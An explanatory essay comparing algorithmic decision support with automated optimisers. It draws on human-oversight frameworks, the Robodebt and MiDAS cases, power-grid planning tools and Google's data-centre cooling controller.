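# Human oversight and decision logging: algorithmic decision support compared with automated optimisation

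## Decision support, automated optimisation and the terms used to compare them

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use algorithms to help decide who receives a loan, which patient a doctor sees first or whose bag the police open at a border. Two designs are common. *Decision support* is software that gives a person a score, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. An *automated optimiser* is software that picks the action that scores best on a stated objective, within stated constraints, and carries it out without anyone approving the individual case. The choice between them affects who can correct a mistake before it does harm, and what records people have if they later contest the result.

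An imaginary benefits office pays a monthly allowance to several thousand households. For each claim, its software estimates how likely it is that the household no longer qualifies. In the advisory version, the software recommends paying or stopping, and a caseworker decides. In the automated version, the software stops the payment itself and sends the letter. Governments have used similar systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to change the result. Both cases appear in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority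 that supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.

### Four steps of a decision

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers split a task into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers would then ask how much of each step the machine does.

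| Step | In the benefits office | Decision support | Automated optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Collect payroll, address and bank records | Software; the caseworker can also phone the claimant | Software |
| Analyse | Estimate the chance that the household no longer qualifies | Software | Software |
| Choose | Pay or stop | Caseworker, with a recommendation on screen | Software |
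| Act | Halt the transfer and send the letter | Software, on the caseworker's instruction | Software |

The two versions differ mainly in who chooses. They share most of the first two steps, and much of the outcome depends on those steps. If the payroll feed runs two months late, both start from the same wrong income figure. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes algorithmic decision support as a chain of human choices: which decisions to support, which data to use and over what period, and what to do with the output. People make these choices in the automated version too, but they make them earlier and about claims in general.

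Parasuraman and his co-authors also set out a ten-level scale, which fits the choosing step best. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Decision support covers levels 2 to 5, and automated optimisation covers level 6 and above.

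The scale is useful as a description, but it may not predict anything. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by the engineer David Kaber, call such schemes a model of "questionable predictive value" and doubt that they help anyone design highly automated systems. Knowing that the benefits office runs at level 5, for example, is not enough to work out how many households will wrongly lose their money.

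### Objective, constraint, recommendation, override, log

An *objective* is the quantity the software tries to make as large (or as small) as possible. Suppose that stopping an invalid claim saves the office 600 euros, and that the office values the harm of wrongly stopping a valid one, such as rent arrears and an appeal, at 2,400 euros. If *p* is the estimated probability that the household no longer qualifies, the expected gain from stopping the payment is

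600*p* − 2,400(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Had the office put the harm at 5,400 euros, the threshold would have been 0.9. The software can estimate *p* from past records. The 2,400 is a judgement about how bad it is to leave a family without money, and somebody in the office has to make it.

A *constraint* is a limit that the software must not break, however high the score. The office might forbid any stop without fourteen days' notice and cap the total at 40 stops a week. If 70 claims pass the threshold in a given week, the optimiser stops the 40 with the largest expected gain and lets payments continue on the other 30.

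In the advisory version, the same arithmetic produces a *recommendation*. For a claim with *p* at 0.86, the expected gain is 180 euros, so the screen shows "stop". The caseworker is the *reviewer*, the person who sees the algorithm's output and can accept, change or reject it. She opens the file, finds that the suspicious income was a single redundancy payment, and continues the allowance. Her decision is an *override* because it departs from the recommendation.

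Overrides can be right or wrong, so measuring a reviewer's accuracy takes two figures. Suppose the software issues 1,000 recommendations and a caseworker overrides 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 19 of the 950 correct ones. Her *detection rate* is 60 per cent and her *false override rate* is 2 per cent. Neither figure means much alone. A caseworker who rejected every recommendation, for example, would have a detection rate of 100 per cent.

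A *decision log* is a stored record of what the algorithm recommended, what the reviewer saw and decided, when, and why. For the redundancy case, it might show a recommendation at 10:14 to stop payment, two documents opened, a decision at 10:31 to pay, and a one-line reason. The automated version has no reviewer, so its log would hold the input data, the objective and constraints in force that day, and the action. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue for recording a longer chain, which they call decision–action lineage, from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the action's effect. The office would then also record whether the household appealed and won.

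### In, on and over the loop

Much of the literature describes the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which the system takes in data and acts. Darapaneni and colleagues define a person *in the loop* as one who approves each decision, a person *on the loop* as one who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person *over the loop* as one who sets objectives and reviews overall results. In the benefits office, the caseworker who signs every stop is in the loop. The supervisor, who watches the day's stops on a dashboard and can freeze any of them, is on the loop. The director, who chose the 2,400-euro figure and reads the monthly totals, is over the loop.

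Darapaneni and colleagues identify a typical failure for each role. The person approving each case starts rubber-stamping as the workload rises, the monitor's attention fades, and the director learns of an individual injustice late, perhaps after the household has missed its rent. They recommend combining the roles according to the stakes, and most real systems already have more than one. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a hospital where a radiologist overrides a wrong reading for one patient, while a governance committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients. The committee's restriction also affects patients who have not yet been scanned.

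The terms for human oversight are used inconsistently. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator (the PDPC), uses both "over the loop" and "on the loop" for a supervisor who can take control. Its example is a satellite navigation system that offers the driver several routes to pick from, which looks more like decision support. The framework also has an "out of the loop" category, where nobody can override the system. Its example of this is a true optimiser, in which a model forecasts an airline's demand and a solver uses the forecast to set the schedule. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists "human-in-command" alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". A supplier who promises "a human over the loop" could therefore mean a supervisor at a screen or a director who receives a monthly report.

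A sharper test is what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in the loop a gate, because the system produces no decision without that person's contribution. They call a person on the loop a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can stop or redirect it. On the ten-level scale, the change from gate to switch comes between levels 5 and 6, though the scale presents it as one more increment. If the caseworker is off sick for a week, households still receive their money at level 5 because nobody approves the recommendations to stop payments, but at level 6 the veto period runs out and the payments end.

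The timing of a review also affects what the reviewer can change. If the software compiles its stops overnight and releases them at noon, after a supervisor has looked through the list, the supervisor can still cancel the stop for an individual household. Someone who reads the log a week later can only change how the system treats the next claims. Baum and Laux count this later reader as a person on the loop. They also count anyone who sets limits in advance and revises them in light of the results, so their category includes most of what others call over the loop. They regard limits set in advance as a different kind of control, which may still work when software acts too fast, and on too many cases, for anyone to check each decision.

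### When advice works like a decision

A system either requires a person's approval or doesn't, but how much that person contributes can vary. If the caseworkers accepted every recommendation for a year, the advisory system would add only their signatures and wage costs, and each household would receive exactly what an automated system applying the same threshold and constraints would have given it.

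Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this condition *quasi-automation*, meaning that people are included as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process. One of his cases is the use of airline passenger records to select travellers for a police search. Officers may in theory ignore a lead, but Wagner argues that they are very unlikely to do so in practice, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate the system. He bases this claim on conversations with people who know the practice and gives no count of leads refused. His point about time has firmer support. He cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that guards have 12 seconds on average to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and he doubts that anyone would have much longer to assess an algorithm's output.

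Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, which can easily be applied to a benefits caseworker. She is closer to a rubber stamp the less time she has per claim, the less qualified she is, the less support she receives and the more she must adapt to the software. She is also closer to one if she cannot see all the relevant information. Personal liability is another warning sign, since an employer may want someone involved mainly to take the blame. The last criterion is agency, which requires that she has the authority to change the result and regularly uses it. Poland's job-seeker system would have done badly on several of these criteria. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

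An agreement rate alone cannot show whether reviewers are deferring to a system or the system is usually right, so Wagner's view that a person who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks agency should be applied with care. The EDPS reports that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Some of that agreement may be due to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. But if the system were right in 95 per cent of cases, a flawless reviewer would agree with it just as often. To tell the two explanations apart, an office needs to look at what reviewers do when the output is wrong, for instance by inserting *seeded cases*, whose output it already knows to be wrong. Deference is also not universal. Meyer cites a review of decision support in clinics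 which found that practitioners used it, on average, in only 34.2 per cent of the events where they could have.

People with the same power to approve also differ in how independently they judge. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. A caseworker could clearly do so if she reads the file before she sees the score. It is harder to tell for one who has used the tool for years and has come to think of households in its risk categories. Her overrides may be a weaker check even though her authority has not changed.

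The classification matters because European data protection law gives people extra safeguards against a *solely automated decision*, which is one taken without *meaningful human involvement*. Such involvement requires review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Wagner fears that organisations will add a person to the process to escape such rules. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, but proposes that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is automated and oversee it accordingly.

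### Three positions and what divides them

One position is that a person should decide each claim based on the record, treating the algorithm's output as one piece of evidence and giving reasons that the household can contest. A second is that an optimiser should decide, within limits that accountable people set in advance and revise as results come in. A third is that individual reviewers are a poor safeguard under either design, and that the effort should go into testing, auditing and the institution around the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give the third position some support in *Humans in the Loop*, where they warn regulators against "carelessly placing a human in the loop", but their remedy is to define the human role properly.

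Part of the disagreement is over two factual questions, whether caseworkers notice wrong recommendations and whether their overrides remove more errors than they introduce. The argument for having a person decide each claim requires caseworkers to do both fairly well, and critics of individual review expect them to do badly. The argument for the optimiser depends more on how much of what matters about a household the office can write down beforehand as an objective and a set of constraints. A programmer could add a rule for the redundancy payment once somebody had noticed the problem, but it is harder to allow for a circumstance that no one has thought of.

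The positions also differ on evidence and responsibility. A caseworker's recorded reason might explain how she reached the decision, or she might have written it only because the form required some text. An optimiser's log can show which rule it applied to a claim without showing whether the rule was a good one. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on how people and machines combine in decisions, asks of any such arrangement who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any meaningful effect. The answers may well differ between a routine change of address and a claim on which a family's rent depends, so people also disagree about which claims an office can safely automate and which it should send to a person.

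## The case for a person who decides each case on the record

People who want a caseworker to decide each claim argue that deciding takes more than predicting. A caseworker can find out facts missing from the database, weigh considerations left out of the software's objective, answer for the result, and listen to the household it affects. Supporters of this approach don't usually claim that caseworkers predict better than software.

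Some who hold this view know the statistics well. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) explains why formulas beat experts and still concludes, "We should tell the actuary that their word isn't the end after all." In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline and urge designers to leave users of algorithmic tools some autonomy. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), all engineers at the French grid operator RTE, write in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators "should remain at the center of decisions".

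### Facts that nobody recorded

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the main difficulty for this position in 1954. He asked whether a formula or a trained person predicts better when both have the same information and only a few outcomes are possible, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In the studies he collected, the formula usually predicted at least as well as the person. In one of the earliest, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois parole applicants in the 1920s a point for each of 21 favourable factors. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Recht also cites a review from 2000 of 136 predictions, in which formulas were clearly more accurate in 46 per cent of cases, people in under 6 per cent, and the rest were close.

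Meehl also gave the best-known reply. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the estimate to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90 per cent.

Recht's explanation of why formulas do so well shows where the broken leg fits. Suppose that a judge scores every prediction and takes the average. Put everyone with identical recorded data into one group, and let *q* be the share of that group for whom the event happened. Under Meehl's rules everyone in the group gets the same prediction *p*, so the group's average score is

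*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0),

where S(*p*, 1) is the score when the event happens and S(*p*, 0) the score when it doesn't. The best *p* therefore depends only on *q* and on the scoring rule. If the judge uses squared error, the best *p* is *q* itself, which for the professor's Fridays is 0.9. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": once people agree to judge predictions by their average, they have more or less agreed that a statistical rule will win. But the leg is not in the recorded data, so the proof doesn't settle how much a person who can see it might add.

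Meehl's answer was to count how often people are right when they claim an exception. Suppose the professor goes to the cinema on 900 of 1,000 Fridays, and a broken leg explains ten of the 100 absences. Predicting "cinema" every week gives 900 correct answers. An observer who departs from the table only for the broken legs gets 910. If she also sees exceptions on 30 ordinary Fridays, she loses about 27 correct answers and gains three, which leaves her with about 886, fewer than if she had always followed the table. The argument from hidden facts therefore holds only if reviewers find real exceptions and don't imagine many others.

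An office can also add a field for any exception it keeps finding, such as the redundancy payment, but that only covers exceptions it already knows about. Recht points out that populations change faster than people update their formulas, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years, so new unrecorded facts keep turning up.

More recent evidence suggests that people do use such facts. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from a trial at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisers decided what to do. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the 520 students in the treatment group and recorded which of 20 listed steps they took, such as sending a student to career counselling. After accounting for everything an algorithm could have known, the researchers found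 that five kinds of step were still related to students' later results. They estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes mention money trouble, personal circumstances and career plans.

Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial to show significant benefits, and its advisers learned about the money trouble by talking to students. A benefits caseworker who has only the same information as the software, and no time to phone anyone, has little chance of discovering a decisive fact that the software lacks.

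The hotline study is closer to her situation. Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate calls about possible child neglect, and a tool gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time, a fault fed wrong inputs, often zeros, into the model. Most of the resulting scores were still close to correct, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers followed the score less often when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers could notice that a score looked odd because they also had the call itself and the administrative records. This finding does not establish whether such overrides improve results overall.

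### Values that do not share a scale

The imaginary benefits office had to put a price of 2,400 euros on wrongly leaving a family without money. Some philosophers doubt that such a figure exists. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) traces this idea back to Aristotle, who held that no single scale measures the true value of both beds and shoes. Its modern example is a choice between two careers where neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as an extra 100 euros a year, would settle the choice, but for most people torn between two careers it wouldn't.

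An optimiser has trouble with choices between incommensurable options, meaning options that have no common measure. If it adds up the objectives using fixed weights, one option nearly always scores highest, if only by a fraction of a point. It can instead list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but some choices between the listed options are agonising and others are easy, and the list does not distinguish them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot, because of how they work, identify when options are incommensurable.

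An optimiser's lack of a common measure for conflicting values doesn't show that a caseworker would do better, because she has none either. Two caseworkers could resolve the same conflict differently, and two households in the same position would then get different answers for no reason that either could accept. But a caseworker can recognise that the choice is hard, ask a colleague and write down which consideration she put first. Sometimes the value missing from a score is an ordinary one. At the Allegheny hotline, the score estimates only certain risks to the child, and workers also have to consider recent investigations and the resources available.

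### How an operator chooses a plan for the grid

Electricity control rooms have made considerable progress in building this kind of choice into software. Operators must keep the power on each line within safe limits. When a line is likely to overload, they can pay power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch, or reroute the current by changing switches in substations. Redispatch and similar measures cost Germany 3.3 billion euros in 2023 and 2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Rerouting costs very little, but there is an enormous number of possible switch combinations.

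Marot and colleagues give an example in which an operator sees two possible problems at 7:00. One could overload lines in the first area at about 9:00, and three remedies would work after the event. The other could strike the second area at 8:30, and its only remedy has to start within a couple of minutes. The forecast may be wrong, and acting in one area may weaken the other. The 9:00 problem disappears from the 8:00 forecast, so waiting was the best course for that problem. The assistant they propose, which was only a design in 2020, would show each problem as a task with its priority, the time left, the available actions and their expected effects, and would store the operator's decision.

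The Dutch grid operator TenneT has put a tool called GridOptions into its control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations and plans one day ahead. The software optimises for five objectives, two concerning how heavily the lines are loaded and three concerning how much switching a plan requires. Nobody sets the relative weights of these objectives beforehand. The software draws many random sets of weights, finds the best sequence of switch settings for each set, and keeps 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another. It then simulates those plans in detail.

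Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded how operators use the result. In outline, they work like this:

1. The operator opens the tool and chooses the day and the forecast.
2. She looks at the default plan, which keeps the connections inside each substation closed all day. For every hour, a table gives the heaviest load on any line, both with all equipment working and with any one element out of service. Yellow and red mark the hours that exceed warning levels.
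3. For a red hour, she opens a second table to see which lines would overload and by how much.
4. She adds alternative plans to the first table. Beside the hourly loads, each row shows how many substations the plan would change.
5. She picks a promising plan and checks its detailed loads in the same way.
6. She opens a drawing of each substation to see exactly which switches to change. People then carry out the switching, because the tool has no control over the grid.

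On one day, changing two substations in the morning removed the predicted overloads for several hours. Simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. For supporters of human decision-making, the benefit is that the operator sees what an extra switching operation would achieve before she decides whether it is worth doing.

Her involvement also limits which plans the software can offer. The first deployment tests a fixed shortlist against each day's forecast, and the team revises the list about once a month. On some days the software could presumably find a better plan than any on the list. One reason for the fixed list was computing time, which is becoming less of a problem. The tool in the 2026 paper, now under test at two European grid operators, loads, optimises and checks a case in under 15 minutes. The other reason was that operators have to understand an unfamiliar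 plan thoroughly before they use it, and a new set each evening would overwhelm them.

All eight senior operators from TenneT completed the evaluation's 11 tasks, most of them without help, and their trust ratings averaged 69 out of 100. The evaluation didn't include cases where the tool's advice was poor, so it shows that operators can use the display, but not that they would catch a mistake. Operators also can't yet ask the software to try again within limits they choose. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes an interface that would let them do this, for example by asking for a plan that covers one region and is ready in under five minutes.

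Other work on grids suggests that conflicting aims don't always need a fresh decision. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes software with a single parameter that sets how strongly switching is favoured over redispatch. On a simulated grid, the middle value left 0.39 per cent of the original congestion, with about a fifth of the redispatch needed when using redispatch alone and 57 per cent of the switching needed when using switching alone. An operator could change the parameter every evening or once a year.

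Researchers can also uncover unstated values. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed plans to grid operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the refusals into written constraints, such as coordinating with neighbouring grids. This weakens the argument from missing values, although the researchers could record only the objections that operators raised to those plans.

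### Why the engineers keep a person in charge

Marot and colleagues argue that full autonomy "falls short" for a system as critical as the grid. Running the grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and the ability to explain what happened, which they think only people could reasonably provide. They also worry that operators who rely on persuasive recommendations will lose their knowledge of the grid and be unable to cope when the software fails. Their description of the AI of 2020 as fast pattern-matching with no ability to reason is no longer fair, but better reasoning doesn't change who has to explain a blackout to the regulator.

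Fuxjäger and colleagues adapted an agent that had learned to run a simulated grid alone. In their real-time assistant, it produces a ranked list of actions in under three seconds and then waits for an operator to confirm one, "to preserve human control and accountability". Their tests also gave a technical reason for caution. When they changed the wind forecast after the software had made its plans, over three quarters of its actions still reduced congestion, but a small share left lines far more overloaded than doing nothing would have.

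Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, treat whether a person should decide as partly a question of timing. Their framework covers power, rail and air traffic and has three modes. The AI can inform a person who keeps full control, the two can share decisions and actions, or the AI can run self-contained functions that a person directs and can take back when something fails. They place GridOptions in the mode with full human control and would explore the others only once it has been shown to be reliable, robust and explainable. They say no single division of work suits every setting, so their position falls short of a principle that a person must always decide.

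Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has already automated a decision its operators used to make (Swissgrid, 2026). A tool advised them on when to buy the reserve energy that keeps supply and demand in balance. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and at one point the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot that selects and activates the cheapest offers itself. Operators now check the results regularly. Swissgrid's account gives no error rate, so it is hard to say how well this works. But the company is still responsible for balancing its grid, and it evidently didn't think this required a person to approve each purchase.

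Accountability is therefore a weaker argument for case-by-case decisions than it first appears. An organisation can answer for an automated system, and a named reviewer may be there mainly to take the blame, as Wagner warned. But a person who has weighed the case can give a reason for that particular outcome, which others can then question. This matters more when a family loses its allowance than when a power station loses a sale.

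### Robodebt, MiDAS and the chance to object

Australia's Robodebt scheme divided the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight. But welfare entitlements depended on what people actually earned each fortnight. Someone who made 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits honestly, appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year. Before the scheme, staff had often checked such mismatches with employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

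In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on this averaging was invalid. When the court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million of it. A Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

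Adding a reviewer to each case might not have helped much. The method itself was unlawful, so an official who followed instructions and checked only the arithmetic would have approved the debt. An official who had to obtain the real payslips would have found many of the errors, and the work would have been slow enough to limit the damage. The Royal Commission found that departmental lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Frontline staff also objected. The scheme continued because senior people didn't act on these warnings, and a caseworker with the power to cancel one debt could not have changed that.

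Michigan's MiDAS system allows a rough comparison between decisions made with and without staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used it to find fraud by matching claimants' statements against employers' records. Where the two disagreed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if there was no reply within ten days it could record a finding of fraud with no staff involved. Penalties reached four times the sum in dispute. When the agency later reviewed its findings, 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

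The gap between 85 and 44 per cent favours human involvement, but the cases were not randomly assigned, and staff may have handled the ones where fraud was more likely. Even the 44 per cent rate means that nearly 10,000 people received a false finding of fraud in cases where staff had some involvement. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process.

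In both schemes the person affected had a formal way to reply, but it often failed. Many of Michigan's questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits, and the system counted a failure to reply against them. A caseworker deciding on the record could at least have seen that the file contained nothing from the claimant, and phoned them.

An appeal hearing held after the decision can correct one case and leave the method in use. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The ruling cancelled one person's debt. The department did not appeal, the decision was not published, and the scheme kept sending out notices for more than two years. Supporters of automation may reasonably say that later appeals are enough, but to protect the others, somebody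 with authority over the method had to read the ruling and stop the notices. To protect anyone before the money was gone, the hearing had to come before the decision. An office could write this requirement for an earlier hearing into an optimiser as a constraint, so that no payment stops until the household has replied or a member of staff has reached them.

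## The case for an optimiser that acts within set limits

Supporters of an automated optimiser agree that people should choose its objective and limits, but they don't think anyone needs to approve each action. They argue that approving every step adds delay and inconsistency once people have defined a good result, ruled out what is unacceptable and arranged to see the outcomes. The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres, where the company first used software to advise people and then let it act directly.

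### How the loop runs

An optimiser repeats a cycle. It measures the current state, forecasts what each available action would lead to, searches for the action with the best forecast, carries it out and measures again. Engineers write the search as a constrained minimisation:

minimise E[*C*(*s*, *a*)] over the permitted actions *a*, subject to *g*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *u*.

Here *s* is the measured state and *C* is the cost, such as the energy a building will use over the next hour. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. The function *g* forecasts a quantity that must stay within bounds, such as the peak temperature, and *u* is the limit on that quantity. The benefits office's arithmetic has the same form if the cost is the negative of the expected gain.

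*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a cooling control system built for large buildings, with two kinds of limit. A limit on an action, such as a minimum pump speed, always holds because the software selects only from actions within it. A limit on an outcome, such as a maximum water temperature, holds only if the forecast is right.

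A cooling plant, for example, might have to keep a server hall at or below 27°C, with four possible settings for the next hour. Several separately trained models make each forecast, and the spread of their answers indicates how uncertain it is. The software follows the method of Luo and colleagues and adds the spread to each forecast, so that a setting has to look good even when the forecast is pessimistic.

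| Setting | Energy forecast (kWh) | Pessimistic energy | Peak forecast (°C) | Pessimistic peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 500 ± 5 | 505 | 24.0 ± 0.3 | 24.3 |
| Run the cooling-tower fans faster and the chiller less | 455 ± 10 | 465 | 25.2 ± 0.5 | 25.7 |
| Switch one chiller off | 400 ± 15 | 415 | 26.6 ± 0.8 | 27.4 |
| Use a combination that the plant has rarely tried | 440 ± 40 | 480 | 25.0 ± 0.6 | 25.6 |

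Switching a chiller off would save the most energy, but the pessimistic peak is above 27°C, so the software discards that option. Of the other three, the rarely tried combination has the lowest central forecast, but that forecast is so uncertain that the software chooses the faster fans. A few minutes later it reads the sensors again and can choose a different setting if the hall is warming faster than expected. The system that Luo and colleagues built occasionally reverses the rule and favours uncertain actions, since it would otherwise learn nothing about settings it never tries.

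### From advice to direct control at Google

Jim Gao, an engineer who helped to design and run Google's data centres, began experimenting with machine learning in 2013. His first models only predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.20 means that cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent to the computers' consumption. Kava (2014), Google's vice-president for data centres, reported that the models predicted PUE with 99.6 per cent accuracy and that staff had used them to adjust the cooling while some servers were offline.

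Two years later the software began to recommend actions. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted future PUE. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a test on a live data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40 per cent and the PUE overhead by 15 per cent. A 15 per cent cut in overhead would lower a PUE of 1.20 to 1.17.

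Operators reviewed these recommendations and carried them out by hand. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao recalled that he and the operators looked at the first recommendations and thought, "There's no way this is right." They tried them anyway and saw energy use drop. Gao now runs a company that sells such systems, so he has an interest in the story. But if his account is accurate, the operators would have missed a real energy saving had they vetoed whatever looked wrong to them.

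The operators asked for automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned some useful practices from the software, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gao later said that the operators were tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes to find out what to do next.

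In the version that Google announced in August 2018, the software acts directly. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot from the sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the combination that is predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits. There are billions of possible actions, and the software excludes any with a low confidence estimate. It checks the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, then sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before the equipment responds.

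Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including the confidence estimate and this double check. The system also checks continuously for broken limits and switches to a neutral state if it finds one, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. The software in the cloud and the plant stay in constant communication. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older rule-based controls then take over. A human command always takes precedence over the software's. Operators no longer have to approve each action but can still stop the system, a change from "gate" to "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms.

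Gamble and Gao report that, at launch, the site used 12 per cent less energy for each unit of cooling than it had in the past, and about 30 per cent less nine months later. The 40 per cent from 2016 came from a short test with a different measure, so the two figures don't show that automation reduced the savings by ten percentage points. Google did, however, keep the automated system within a narrower range of settings for safety, and accepted that it would save less. Neither announcement states how often operators took over or how often the software broke a limit. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings reported for such systems are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

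How Google runs its cooling now is less certain. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported in January that the system "now makes recommendations that human operators review and implement", with more automation planned. This would mean Google had returned to the earlier design. But the magazine gives no source, and its description closely matches the 2016 arrangement. It also turns the 15 per cent cut in overhead into a 15 per cent improvement in PUE itself, which is a much larger change. Gao stated in Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* in 2018 that direct control was live in multiple data centres and that Google planned to extend it. Four years later, Luo and colleagues still referred to an algorithm "used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". The magazine has probably repeated an old description. But Google seems to have published nothing more recent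 to settle the matter, so nobody outside the company can say how many of its sites run under direct control in 2026.

A smaller dispute concerns what kind of software the Google system is. Gao calls it reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed example, because the public record doesn't rule out a more conventional controller that plans from predictions. The distinction matters little for oversight, since either way software chooses the action and carries it out.

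### A controlled test in two buildings

Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tested a similar algorithm under better conditions. The sites were a university's cooling plant and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the optimiser and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. The optimiser used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex. It kept within the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based controller.

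These savings are smaller than Google's, but they are easier to believe. Trane had also tuned its own controller before the test, so the optimiser may have had less room to improve on that controller than on one in an ordinary building. Part of the saving came from sometimes using more power in the cooling towers to produce colder water, which let the chillers run more efficiently and reduced total power use.

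However, the test compared one automatic system with another. Neither the test nor Google's announcements compare direct control with people carrying out the same software's recommendations at the same site over the same period. The evidence that direct control is better therefore rests mostly on the operators' complaint about the work of carrying out recommendations. The complaint is serious, because a recommendation saves nothing if nobody has time to carry it out. Swissgrid's operators had the same problem with their advisory tool before the company turned it into an autopilot.

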